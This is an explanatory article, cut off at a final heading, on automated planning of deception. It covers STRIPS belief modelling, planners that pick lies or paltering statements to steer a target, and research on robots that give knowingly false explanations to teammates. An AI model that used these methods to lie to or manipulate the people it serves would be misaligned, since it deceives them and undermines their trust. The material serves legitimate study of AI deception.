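# Automated planning of deception: modelling and changing what another agent believes

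## States, actions, goals and false beliefs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can work out a course of action in advance. Such a program, called a planner, takes a description of the present situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The goal is usually physical, such as getting a container to the right port. To plan a deception, the planner must also create a false belief in another agent or use one the agent already has. The agent that plans the deception is the deceiver, and the agent whose beliefs it wants to affect is the target. Most work on the subject builds on a way of describing actions that was developed in robotics around 1970.

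### Atoms, actions and plans

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. The actions of the robot, Shakey, included turning, pushing objects and blocking doors with them, according to *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024). The original program represented the world as a set of logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check whether an action was possible. Later researchers restricted the formulas to plain facts, and "STRIPS" now usually means this simpler language. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research had often relied on their representation for many years.

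Plain facts, such as at(letter,study) and in(Bob,hall), are atoms. A state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. Under the closed-world assumption, every atom outside the set counts as false. This keeps descriptions short, because they don't have to list all the rooms the letter is not in. However, a state cannot leave a fact open, so the planner always has complete information about where everything is.

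A classical planning problem, in the form that Aiello and Georgievski give, consists of a set of atoms, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. The goal is itself a set of atoms, the ones that have to be true at the end, and it leaves all others free. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), add effects Add(a), which are the atoms it makes true, and delete effects Del(a), the atoms it makes false. It applies in a state S if S contains everything in Pre(a), and it then produces the new state

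S′ = (S \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

Applying an action to a state removes the atoms the action deletes, then inserts the atoms it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state where it is executed and the final state contains the goal.

Atoms in neither list stay as they were. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) contrast this convention with an earlier system by Cordell Green, which needed a special axiom to state that objects keep their positions while the robot moves. After every move, Green's system might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes chose to list only what changes, expecting this to save a great deal of search. The same default suits beliefs rather well, since people who see and hear nothing new mostly keep their beliefs.

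Some papers, including Aiello and Georgievski's and *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* by Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), apply the deletions last: (S ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a). The two versions give different results only when an atom is in both lists. Such an atom ends up true if the deletions come first and false if they come last. This can happen when actions have parameters. For example, Fikes and Nilsson's operator push(k,m,n) moves the robot and an object k from place m to place n by deleting the atoms that locate them at m and adding the atoms that locate them at n. If n equals m, the same atoms are in both lists. The robot and the object then stay where they were if additions come last, but the state has no location for either if deletions come last. Deleting first is therefore the safer convention. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, also flag the order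 as important in a proof about the difficulty of planning, where additions have to come last.

People who use planners today mostly write their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same tasks. A PDDL file contains one template for each action, and the planner fills in the names of the objects. One template can produce a very large number of actions. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million versions of a single loading action in a problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

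### Ann, Bob and the letter

Ann, Bob and a letter are in the study. The action send-out(Bob) gets Bob to leave for the hall. It requires in(Bob,study), deletes that atom and adds in(Bob,hall). In the action carry, Ann takes the letter to the kitchen. This action requires in(Ann,study) and at(letter,study), deletes both, and adds in(Ann,kitchen) and at(letter,kitchen). Suppose the goal is to have the letter in the kitchen and Bob in the hall. Neither action deletes any of the other's preconditions, so either order works.

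| | send-out(Bob), then carry | carry, then send-out(Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,study), at(letter,study) | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,study), at(letter,study) |
| After one action | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,study) | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,study), at(letter,kitchen) |
| After both | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen) | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen) |

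The six atoms in the example allow 2⁶ = 64 states. The two actions reach only four of them, and both routes end in the same state.

We now assume that Bob sees whatever happens in the room he is in but cannot see into the study from the hall. If Ann takes the letter before sending him out, he sees her take it. If she sends him out first and then takes it, he falsely believes it is still in the study, because he last saw it there and has no reason to think it has moved.

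A planner that works with these six atoms cannot prefer one order to the other. A goal is a condition on the final state, and both orders end in the same state, so either both achieve the goal or neither does. The planner also cannot correctly predict what Bob will do after each order. He will look for the letter in the study after only one of them, but the planner must make the same prediction for both because it predicts from the same state.

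If a designer forces the misleading order by giving carry the extra precondition in(Bob,hall), the designer has worked out the deception by hand, and the planner only follows a rule about rooms. The rule fails if Bob can look through a window or meets someone who tells him the letter has moved. The model has no record of what Bob believes. Planners for deception add one using belief atoms, such as "Bob believes the letter is in the study", which can be true while at(letter,study) is false.

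### Effects that depend on who is present

For the order of the actions to matter, carry must have a different effect when Bob is watching. The usual way to do this is with a conditional effect, which happens only if a stated condition holds when the agent performs the action. Edwin Pednault made such effects the main feature of a planning language called ADL in 1987, and PDDL has them too. Suppose carry keeps its earlier effects and also adds the atom saw(Bob,carry) if in(Bob,study) is true. The final state then contains saw(Bob,carry) if Ann carries the letter before sending Bob out, but not if she sends him out first. If the planner allows negated atoms in goals, the goal can require that saw(Bob,carry) be false.

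Two separate actions could replace the single one, a carry-watched that requires in(Bob,study) and a carry-unwatched that requires in(Bob,hall). Two are enough when Bob is the only observer, but ten people, each of whom may be in the study or out of it, would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions.

### How hard the search is

Even without beliefs, planning is very hard in the worst case. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds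 even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects, counting both adds and deletes, which is fewer than the four effects of carry.

Planning is limited more by time than by memory. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long, but Bylander shows that a program can decide whether a plan exists without writing it down. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way, with a limit of N/2 steps. The halving stops after about log₂ N rounds. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so N need not exceed 2ⁿ. The program therefore needs at most about n rounds and stores only about n states at once. Bylander also shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, by turning each possible step of a memory-limited computer into a planning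 action.

Delete effects cause much of the difficulty. If actions could only add atoms, every useful step would make at least one more atom true, so a shortest plan could not have more steps than there are atoms. If preconditions could also only require atoms to be true, never false, the problem would be tractable. Planners for deception cannot do without delete effects, because a false belief often arises when a fact stops being true and an agent still believes it.

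These results concern the worst case, and Aiello and Georgievski caution that they may reveal very little about the problems people actually pose. Planning researchers usually also compare their programs on benchmark problems. Theorists still work from Bylander's results, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) do in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*.

### What counts as deception

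The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The most common objection is that this excludes cases where the target already held the false belief. Someone who keeps another person from discovering a mistake also deceives, if that person would otherwise have given up the mistaken belief. The amended definition of deception is intentionally causing or maintaining a false belief.

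The letter example shows why a planner needs the amended definition. Bob believed, correctly, that the letter was in the study. Without giving him a new belief, Ann made this one false by moving the letter, and kept him from noticing. Her plan clearly meets the amended definition, but some philosophers also require the deceiver to produce the evidence on which the false belief rests. Ann's plan may not meet that requirement, because Bob's evidence is his own earlier look at the letter and she only kept further evidence from him.

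However, hiding evidence does not always amount to deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who hides part of a newspaper to keep someone else from learning of a distant earthquake. Some philosophers count this as deception, while others reply that the victim is ignorant rather than mistaken. If Bob had never known where the letter was, sending him out would only have kept him ignorant.

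Lying is narrower than deceiving. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to someone, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. Sending Bob out is not a lie, because Ann states nothing. If Bob later asks her where the letter is and she answers "in the study", she lies. If she answers "it was in the study when you went out", she tells the truth, but Bob will probably draw the same false conclusion. Philosophers call using a true statement to mislead someone "paltering". A rule against asserting anything false in its own model is therefore not enough to make a planner honest, because it could still palter or choose when to send Bob out of the room.

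Whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it, not on whether it is true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas an attempt to deceive is deception only if it succeeds. For a planner, a lie is therefore a statement that is false in the planner's own model of the world. This definition does not require an intention to be believed. Some philosophers also omit that requirement, and hold that a student who denies to a dean that he cheated is lying even if he does not expect to be believed and only wants to avoid punishment.

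Some planning researchers prefer to define deception without belief or intention. Price and colleagues explain that both notions are problematic when the agent is a machine, and that some practitioners therefore call an agent deceptive if its behaviour "has the potential to mislead", a phrase they take from earlier work. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) gives another reason to widen the definition, which is that deception sometimes benefits the deceived as well. Behaviour is also easier to measure than belief or intention. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, for instance, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) can test for deception by calculating whether an observer who infers goals from actions would rate the real goal as no more likely than some other goal. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) keeps the target's false belief in its definition but requires only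 that the outcome serve the system's objectives, whatever the system intends.

The drawback is that a plan that misleads by accident becomes hard to tell from one that misleads by design. A planner with the purely physical goal may return a plan with send-out before carry because it tried that order first. This plan could mislead Bob, so it is deceptive by the behavioural definition, but not by the intentional one, because nothing in the problem concerned what Bob would believe.

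Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, try to keep intention in the definition of deception while defining intention by behaviour. They say an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It gains 2 points if it is not attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is to retreat. The other side wants to attack only a weak signaller, and attacks if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by standing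 its ground, so it stands its ground. The other side does not attack, and by the paper's definition the weak signaller has deceived it. A submarine whose honest message arrives garbled has not deceived anyone, nor has a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify what an agent believes or intends.

The difficulty is smaller with a planner, because its goal is explicit and anyone can change the problem and run it again. Suppose the goal is for the letter to be in the kitchen while Bob still believes it is in the study. If Bob is asleep in his chair, he will keep that belief whatever Ann does, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan drops send-out and returns only carry. So when Bob is awake, the plan includes send-out to preserve his belief. Given the physical goal instead, the same planner sends Bob to the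 hall whether he is asleep or awake.

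## Representing two agents whose beliefs differ

A planner can pursue the goal "the letter is in the kitchen and Bob believes it is in the study" only if the problem description records what Bob believes. A designer can write that record by hand, either as a separate state for Bob or as extra atoms in a single state. If Bob is wrong about what actions do rather than where things are, the description must include his version of the actions.

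### A second state for the target

Christian (2004), in *Strategic Deception in Agents*, a thesis about a planner that chooses lies, keeps two states for a target that is carrying out a plan. RW is the real world and AM is the agent's model of it. Each action a that the target performs changes both in the same way:

RW′ = (RW ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a)

AM′ = (AM ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a)

An action changes only the atoms in its lists, so any other difference between the two states stays in place.

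Suppose Ann has sent Bob to the hall and then carried the letter to the kitchen. Send-out changes both states, because Bob takes part in it, but carry changes only the true one, because he doesn't see it. Bob now wants the letter. He can use two actions, return and take. Return moves him from the hall to the study. Take requires in(Bob,study) and at(letter,study), deletes at(letter,study) and adds has(Bob,letter). Bob plans from his own state, and his plan is return followed by take.

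| | True state | Bob's state |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bob acts | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen) | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,study) |
| After return | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,study), at(letter,kitchen) | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,study), at(letter,study) |
| When he tries take | Not applicable, because at(letter,study) is false | Applicable, and adds has(Bob,letter) |

Ann's planner needs both columns because it uses the state Bob believes in to predict what he will try and the true state to predict what will happen when he tries it. If Ann only wanted to get Bob back into the study, his failed plan would serve her as well as a successful one.

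A real Bob would probably notice the missing letter as soon as he walked in. Christian covers this with observation rules. For example, a target at a place learns, for every object, whether it is there. Christian's target stops when it finds that a precondition of its next action is false, or that something the deceiver told it is false. So after the return action, the rule would correct Bob's state, and he would give up before trying the take action. The observation rules are essential because the pseudocode tests preconditions only against AM. If no rule revealed that the letter was gone, the take action would go ahead and add has(Bob,letter) to the true state too. Testing every precondition in both states avoids this.

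In Christian's model only the target acts, and everything it believes at the start is true, so its false beliefs come from what the deceiver tells it. When Ann also acts, the model needs a rule for which of her actions change Bob's state. If each agent has a separate state, the program that updates the states contains this rule. An ordinary planner searches through single states, so it cannot include the rule.

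### Belief atoms in a single state

The designer can work around this by renaming every atom p in Bob's state to "Bob-believes p" and merging the two states into one. The carry action keeps its earlier preconditions and effects, and the rule about what Bob sees becomes a conditional effect. When in(Bob,study) is true, carry also adds Bob-believes at(letter,kitchen) and deletes Bob-believes at(letter,study).

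To keep the example short, the table tracks Bob's beliefs about the letter only. The goal is at(letter,kitchen) together with Bob-believes at(letter,study).

| | send-out(Bob), then carry | carry, then send-out(Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,study), at(letter,study), Bob-believes at(letter,study) | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,study), at(letter,study), Bob-believes at(letter,study) |
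| After one action | in(Ann,study), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,study), Bob-believes at(letter,study) | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,study), at(letter,kitchen), Bob-believes at(letter,kitchen) |
| After both | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen), Bob-believes at(letter,study) | in(Ann,kitchen), in(Bob,hall), at(letter,kitchen), Bob-believes at(letter,kitchen) |
| Goal reached? | Yes | No |

Neither action can happen twice, so the only other options are to do nothing or to perform just one. If Ann only carries the letter, Bob sees her, and if she only sends him out, the letter stays in the study. Sending Bob out and then carrying the letter is therefore the only plan, and any planner that supports conditional effects can find it.

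Such a planner treats Bob-believes at(letter,study) as just another name, unconnected to at(letter,study), so the designer has to supply every connection between them. If the designer forgets the deletion in carry's conditional effect and Ann moves the letter while Bob watches, Bob ends up believing that it is in both rooms. The goal requires only that he believe it is in the study, so the planner returns carry alone as a deception, even though Bob sees Ann move the letter. Later planners prevent this kind of mistake by generating the belief effects automatically.

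An agent must also be able to lose a false belief. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017), the report of a research seminar, describes how knowledge can turn into false belief when an agent observes an action only partly, and warns that in several formalisms the agent may then be unable to recover. With belief atoms, Bob recovers only if the designer gives the return action a conditional effect that deletes Bob-believes at(letter,study) when at(letter,study) is false. Without this effect, Bob can stand in the study, see no letter, and still believe it is there.

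Belief atoms can also represent ignorance. If neither belief atom about the letter is true, Bob has no idea where it is. A goal can therefore require that Bob be mistaken or only that he be ignorant, which is the distinction philosophers draw between deceiving someone and keeping them in the dark. The absence of Bob-believes p means only that Bob does not believe p, so the designer needs another atom to represent his believing that p is false. A second state under the closed-world assumption cannot represent ignorance, because it gives Bob a belief about every fact. Christian avoids this by storing negated facts explicitly, so that a fact and its negation can both be missing from the target's model. Neither encoding, as it stands, can represent Bob thinking that the letter is in the study or the kitchen without knowing which, but models built from possible worlds can.

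### Statements as actions

Ann can also change what Bob believes by talking to him. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) treated requests and statements as planning actions with preconditions and effects, so that a planner could mix them with physical actions. They used the STRIPS default that any fact not listed in an action's effects stays the same.

In one of Cohen and Perrault's examples, a system wants a man called John to leave a room, much as Ann wants Bob to leave the study. The system makes a request, which requires that John be able to leave and only makes him believe that the system wants him to go. Given this belief, a further step, cause-to-want, makes John want to go, and he then leaves. The action send-out combines all these steps into one. Cohen and Perrault admit that cause-to-want trivialises what it takes to get someone to want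 something.

Informing has the same two-step structure. Leaving out the condition that the speaker wants to perform the act, their first definitions are:

- **inform(speaker, hearer, p)** requires that the speaker believes p, and adds that the hearer believes that the speaker believes p.
- **convince(speaker, hearer, p)** requires that the hearer believes that the speaker believes p, and adds that the hearer believes p.

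The division lets a hearer refuse to believe a statement without undoing the fact that the speaker made it.

The designer permits lying by deleting the precondition of inform. Suppose the letter is already in the kitchen, Ann cannot move it, and Bob is in the hall and does not know where it is. With the precondition in place, Ann cannot tell Bob that the letter is in the study, because she does not believe it, and the planner finds no plan. Once the precondition is deleted, inform followed by convince reaches the goal. The number of things Ann can say doubles, since she can now assert or deny each atom regardless of its truth.

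Keeping the precondition prevents lies but not deception. If the letter is still in the study, Ann can truthfully tell Bob so and carry it to the kitchen afterwards. She was sincere when she spoke, so the precondition allows this plan. To exclude it, a designer would need a condition on what Bob believes at the end, as well as the one on what Ann believes when she speaks.

Cohen and Perrault later changed the precondition from "the speaker believes p" to plain p. They wanted a planner to be able, for example, to ask a child to tell someone where a key is without having to believe beforehand that the child knows. Their system evaluates p in the planner's own model, so the planner itself must believe p. Removing the revised precondition permits exactly the statements that count as lies for a planner. The revised definition does let a planner use a messenger who disbelieves the message, and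 Cohen and Perrault note that such a messenger could be accused of insincerity.

Lying requires more deeply nested beliefs than the goal in the letter example. A successful liar believes p, and believes that the hearer believes that the liar believes not-p. Cohen and Perrault count three levels of belief in this case, and a fourth for a hearer who realises the speaker has lied. Ann's planner leaves the outermost level implicit, because the whole state is her view of the world, but it still needs atoms of the form "Bob believes that Ann believes p".

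The convince action can also make a liar believe her own lie, as Cohen and Perrault point out in a note. Once Bob has accepted Ann's lie, Ann believes that Bob believes it. This satisfies the precondition of convince with the roles reversed, so Ann can now be convinced too. Since the state is Ann's view of the world, this would put at(letter,study) back among the facts, and the planner would treat the letter as being in two rooms. Cohen and Perrault call this behaviour bizarre and say it arises because nothing records why an agent believes something. They also accept that a hearer needs more than the speaker's word to be convinced.

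### When the target is wrong about what actions do

Bob can be right about every atom in the state and still make bad predictions if his action model is wrong. Suppose he thinks the kitchen is locked to anyone without a key, so his version of carry has the extra precondition has(Ann,key). Bob knows that Ann has no key, so he concludes that the letter cannot end up in the kitchen. Inspecting the whole house before she acts would not correct him, because he would find everything as he expected.

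In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) study such disagreements to explain a robot's plans to people. Their example is the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. In the robot's model, the move action requires hand-tucked and crouched to be true, and the tuck action makes both true. The human thinks that move has neither precondition and that tuck only tucks the arm. To bring a block to another place, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down, but the human sees no reason for the tuck.

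The robot explains itself by correcting the human's model just enough for the plan to make sense. Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a set of facts, such as "move has precondition hand-tucked" or "the initial state contains p", and search through models as an ordinary planner searches through states. The search begins at the human's model, and each step adds or removes one fact. It ends at a model M in which the robot's plan π costs no more than the cheapest plan:

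C(π, M) = C\*(M)

C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. For the Fetch, the only correction needed is that moving requires a tucked arm. The facts in a model include the initial state, so the same method can correct a mistake about where things are. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) draws on this method for robots whose users hold false beliefs about the state of the world.

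The Fetch's explanation is true, but it leaves two of the human's three errors uncorrected. The human still doesn't know that the robot must crouch or that tucking makes it crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues consider such omissions useful, and compare them to teaching Newtonian physics in high school and relativity in college. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, are less comfortable with them, and note that a minimal explanation could be called a lie by omission when it relies on the human's false beliefs to stay short. If deception has to be intentional, the Fetch's explanation probably doesn't qualify, because its purpose is brevity and the search doesn't reward keeping the human wrong.

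Modelling outright lies also requires dropping the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues keep this rule, but note that a planner without it could give explanations it knows to be untrue. Each correction is in effect an inform action whose content is a fact about the model, so dropping the rule amounts to removing the precondition that the speaker believes p. Later work dropped the rule, which the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes as a way to "hijack the model reconciliation process".

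Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give an example from a search and rescue team in a building after an earthquake. One member takes a roundabout route, and a teammate, who has only the original floor plan, asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and an honest explanation has to mention all of them. Falsely saying that a particular door is blocked is quicker and also makes the route look sensible, but it leaves the teammate's map wrong about the door as well as the rubble.

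Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked three groups of 49, 50 and 48 people recruited online what they thought of such behaviour. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot. About 60 per cent of the third group approved of the lie about the door. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, approval held up only in that group. People were more tolerant of an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, and only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to it. Opinion split into two camps across all the scenarios. Sreedharan and colleagues later summarised the result as showing that lay users seem open to deception that is sure to help the team, which is rather generous given the split. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence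 of how people would react to a real robot that had lied to them.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a liar has many more models to search than a truthful explainer. If two models differ in three facts, truthful corrections can produce only 2³ = 8 models. In the original letter example, with six atoms and two actions, each atom could be a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect of each action, and could also be in the initial state or the goal. That makes 48 possible facts and 2⁴⁸ models, about 281 trillion. They suggest that telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier. This does not always follow, because the larger space may contain a shorter explanation, as with the blocked door. In the letter example, a search for a lie that changes one fact would have to check only 48 models.

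### Size, and mistakes about the target

| | Separate states | Belief atoms | Differing action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs it can express | False beliefs about facts | False beliefs about facts, ignorance, and beliefs about beliefs | False beliefs about what actions require and do |
| What the designer adds | A rule for which actions change the target's state | A conditional effect for each belief that an action can change | A second description of the actions |
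| Size with n atoms | 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ pairs of states for one target | 2²ⁿ states for one target, more with nested beliefs | 2ᴷ models for K differences |
| Can an ordinary planner solve it? | Not without an extra program | Yes, if it accepts conditional effects | Yes for each model, but another search has to choose the model |

With one target and no nested beliefs, separate states and belief atoms give the same number of combinations, which is 4,096 for the six atoms of the letter example. Adding "Bob believes that Ann believes p" for each atom raises the number to 2¹⁸ = 262,144. Nesting also requires more conditional effects. If ten people might watch Ann carry the letter, ten effects are needed to record where each of them thinks it is, and another 90 to record where each of them believes each of the others thinks it is.

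When the agents' action models differ, the search is slow because it has to solve a planning problem for every model it visits. Chakraborti and colleagues timed it on four block-stacking problems. When they increased the number of differences between the models from three to ten, the time to find a shortest explanation rose from 2 to 48 seconds on the easiest problem, and from 18 seconds to almost two hours on the hardest.

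A more serious weakness is that every encoding treats the deceiver's model as the truth. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists this as an assumption of model reconciliation, along with the agent having access to an approximation of the human's model. Either assumption can be false. Suppose Bob can see into the study from the hall. The conditional effect of carry is then wrong, but the planner still returns send-out followed by carry and counts the goal as reached. Ann would discover a mistake about a physical fact, such as whether the kitchen door was open, when she tried the door, but she may not discover her mistake about Bob until he walks into the kitchen to fetch the letter.

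To predict the target correctly, the deceiver must know how the target reasons as well as what it believes. Christian assumes that the target always finds a shortest plan, while the deceiver uses a faster planner that may miss one, so the target may find a short plan that the deceiver never considered. Christian accepts this risk because human deceivers face it too. Model reconciliation, in its original form, assumes that the human plans as well as the robot does, and small errors about what the human knows can make its explanations fail. For example, if the Fetch's user has already heard that moving requires crouching, the one-line explanation fails because the user thinks that the robot also needs a separate crouch action. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also compute longer explanations that still work if the user learns more about the robot.

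The deceiver may also be wrong about the world. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that relies on a faulty sensor when it lies for the good of its team. The lie may do harm the robot did not foresee, and they expect people to judge such harm more harshly than an honest mistake. A rescuer who believes a door is blocked may not try it later, even if it has become the only way out.

A deceiver that is unsure about the target can plan for several versions of it. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, provide a suitable notation, although they use it for an observer who is unsure how another agent's actions work. They mark some preconditions and effects as possible, and K such marks stand for 2ᴷ models, so five marks give 32. If Ann's only doubt is whether Bob can see into the study from the hall, there are two models,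 and a cautious planner would accept only a plan that works in both. Sending Bob to the hall would no longer be enough, and Ann would have to send him somewhere out of sight of the study.

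## Choosing statements that steer another agent's plan

In the letter example, send-out(Bob) always works, so Ann can plan without considering why Bob would want to leave. A deceiver without such an action can often use a goal the target already has. If Bob is looking for his glasses, Ann can say they are in the hall, and he will go there to get them.

Christian wrote a program, the Deception Planner, that searches for statements of this kind. It takes the true state, a model of the target, and one or more ulterior goals, which are atoms that the deceiver wants the target to make true without knowing that anyone wants them. It returns a list of statements, each true or false, and making these statements is the deceiver's only action. They succeed if the target, planning for its own goals with the information it now has, chooses a plan that also achieves the ulterior goals. R. Michael Young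 supervised the thesis, and he and Christian also published the approach in a 2004 conference paper.

Christian's opening example is about Danielle, whose car has broken down. She is walking to a gas station to phone for help when a passer-by tells her the phone there is out of order and offers her the one in his house. The passer-by is a serial killer. Danielle's goal is to have the car towed, and the killer's ulterior goal is for her to be in the house. In the formal version, he makes three statements: there is a phone in the house (true), it works (false), and the phone at the gas station does not work (false). The lie about his phone makes going to the house look like a way to get the car towed. The lie about the other phone rules out the equally short plan of calling from the gas station.

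Christian uses the term "candidate plan" for the plan the deceiver hopes the target will choose. A competing plan looks at least as good to the target but does not achieve the deceiver's ulterior goals.

### GOLEM and Mouth of Truth

Two earlier programs dropped the usual assumption that artificial agents tell each other the truth. In *Deceiving in GOLEM*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) put two agents in a blocks world, a standard planning problem in which agents stack blocks into towers. The agents have different abilities and conflicting goals. For example, Eve may want one large tower while Adam wants two smaller ones. Eve can lie to Adam about what she can do, and whether he helps depends on his attitude towards her. The agents also differ in how readily they deceive. A lazy agent lies to avoid work it could do itself, while a pragmatic one lies only when it has to.

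Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013) note in *The Great Deceivers* that GOLEM's agents can also lie about their goals or personality. They cannot lie about the requests they have made or plan to make, because that would require reasoning about another agent's reasoning. Christian mainly objects that GOLEM does not use a model of the target's goals and beliefs to shape the lies. Eve can get Adam to help, but she does not work out which false belief would make Adam's own best plan useful to her.

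The other program, Mouth of Truth, chooses what to say by calculating how a statement will affect the listener's beliefs. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, represent those beliefs with probabilities. The program uses a Bayesian network, in which each node is a belief and each link records how likely one belief is given another. It can therefore attack a belief without mentioning it. Suppose a listener thinks it is as likely as not that it rained last night, that the ground is wet in the morning with probability 0.95 if it rained, and that it is wet with probability 0.1 if it did not. A speaker who wants the listener to think it stayed dry can say that the ground is dry. If the listener accepts this, the probability of rain falls to

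(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

The speaker has said nothing about rain, so the deception is less directly attributable to the speaker. Other safe methods include claiming to be uncertain, which is very hard to disprove, and later blaming an unreliable source. De Rosis and colleagues also consider how plausible a statement is and how informed the speaker seems. They applied the program to a simplified version of Turing's imitation game, and revised part of their method after an evaluation study. Dias and colleagues point out that the speaker has no separate model of the listener, a weakness that makes the speaker act as if the listener had the same beliefs and reasoned in the same way.

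Mouth of Truth works out how to make someone believe a given fact. The Deception Planner works out which facts the target would have to believe, and assumes that the target will believe them. Christian suggests that the two could work together.

### The model of the target

The thesis works through one example in full, in a building with five rooms. The start-room leads to room-a, and room-a leads to both room-b and ug-room. Room-b leads on to the goal-room, but ug-room is a dead end. The key is in room-a. The target wants to be in the goal-room with the key, and the deceiver wants it to be in ug-room with the key. (The "ug" stands for "ulterior goal".)

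| Part of the model | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the target wants to be true at the end | at(target,goal-room), has(target,key) |
| Operators | The actions available to the target | move, take |
| Knowledge, K | Facts about which the target will not believe a lie | at(target,start-room) |
| Beliefs, B | Facts the target accepts until someone denies them | The four connections between rooms, in both directions |
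| Plan metric | How the target compares plans | Number of actions |
| Observation rules | What the target notices, and when | It always sees where it is and what it carries, and sees the contents and connections of the room it is in |
| Control cycle | How the target carries out a plan and when it gives up | The same for every problem |

K and B are disjoint subsets of the true initial state I. The target starts out with incomplete beliefs but no false ones. Knowledge and belief differ here only in whether the deceiver can overwrite a fact, whereas philosophers usually distinguish them by truth or justification. The target will believe whatever it hears about a fact in neither set, such as where the key is.

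The deceiver's statements either add a fact or deny one that the target believes. If F is the set of added facts and N the set of denied ones, the target plans from the state

U = (K ∪ B ∪ F) \ N.

Since everything in B is true, denying a belief is always a lie, but an added fact may be true or false. Some true statements are usually necessary, because the target can plan only with facts it has. In the example, the target cannot plan to pick up the key until someone tells it where the key is.

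An observation rule has a trigger and an effect. When the trigger is true, the target learns whether each fact in the effect is true. In the rule for rooms, the trigger is at(target,x) for any room x, and the effect covers each object that might be in x and each room that might connect to x. The rule about the target's own location and possessions has an empty trigger, so it always fires, and the deceiver can never lie about those facts.

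In the control cycle, the target stops before an action if it believes that a precondition is false or if the observation rules have exposed a false statement. It stops even if its plan does not depend on that statement, because it no longer trusts anything it heard. It ignores statements that its own actions have made out of date, so when it takes the key out of room-a, it does not conclude that the deceiver lied about the key being there.

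A set of statements solves the problem if it leads the target to a candidate plan that meets these conditions:

- After some step s, all the ulterior goals are true at the same time.
- No lie comes to light before step s, and neither s nor any earlier step depends on a lie.
- Every plan that would satisfy the target but miss the ulterior goals is longer.

What happens after step s makes no difference to the deceiver. The ulterior goals may become false again, and the target may never reach its own goals.

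### Searching for the candidate plan

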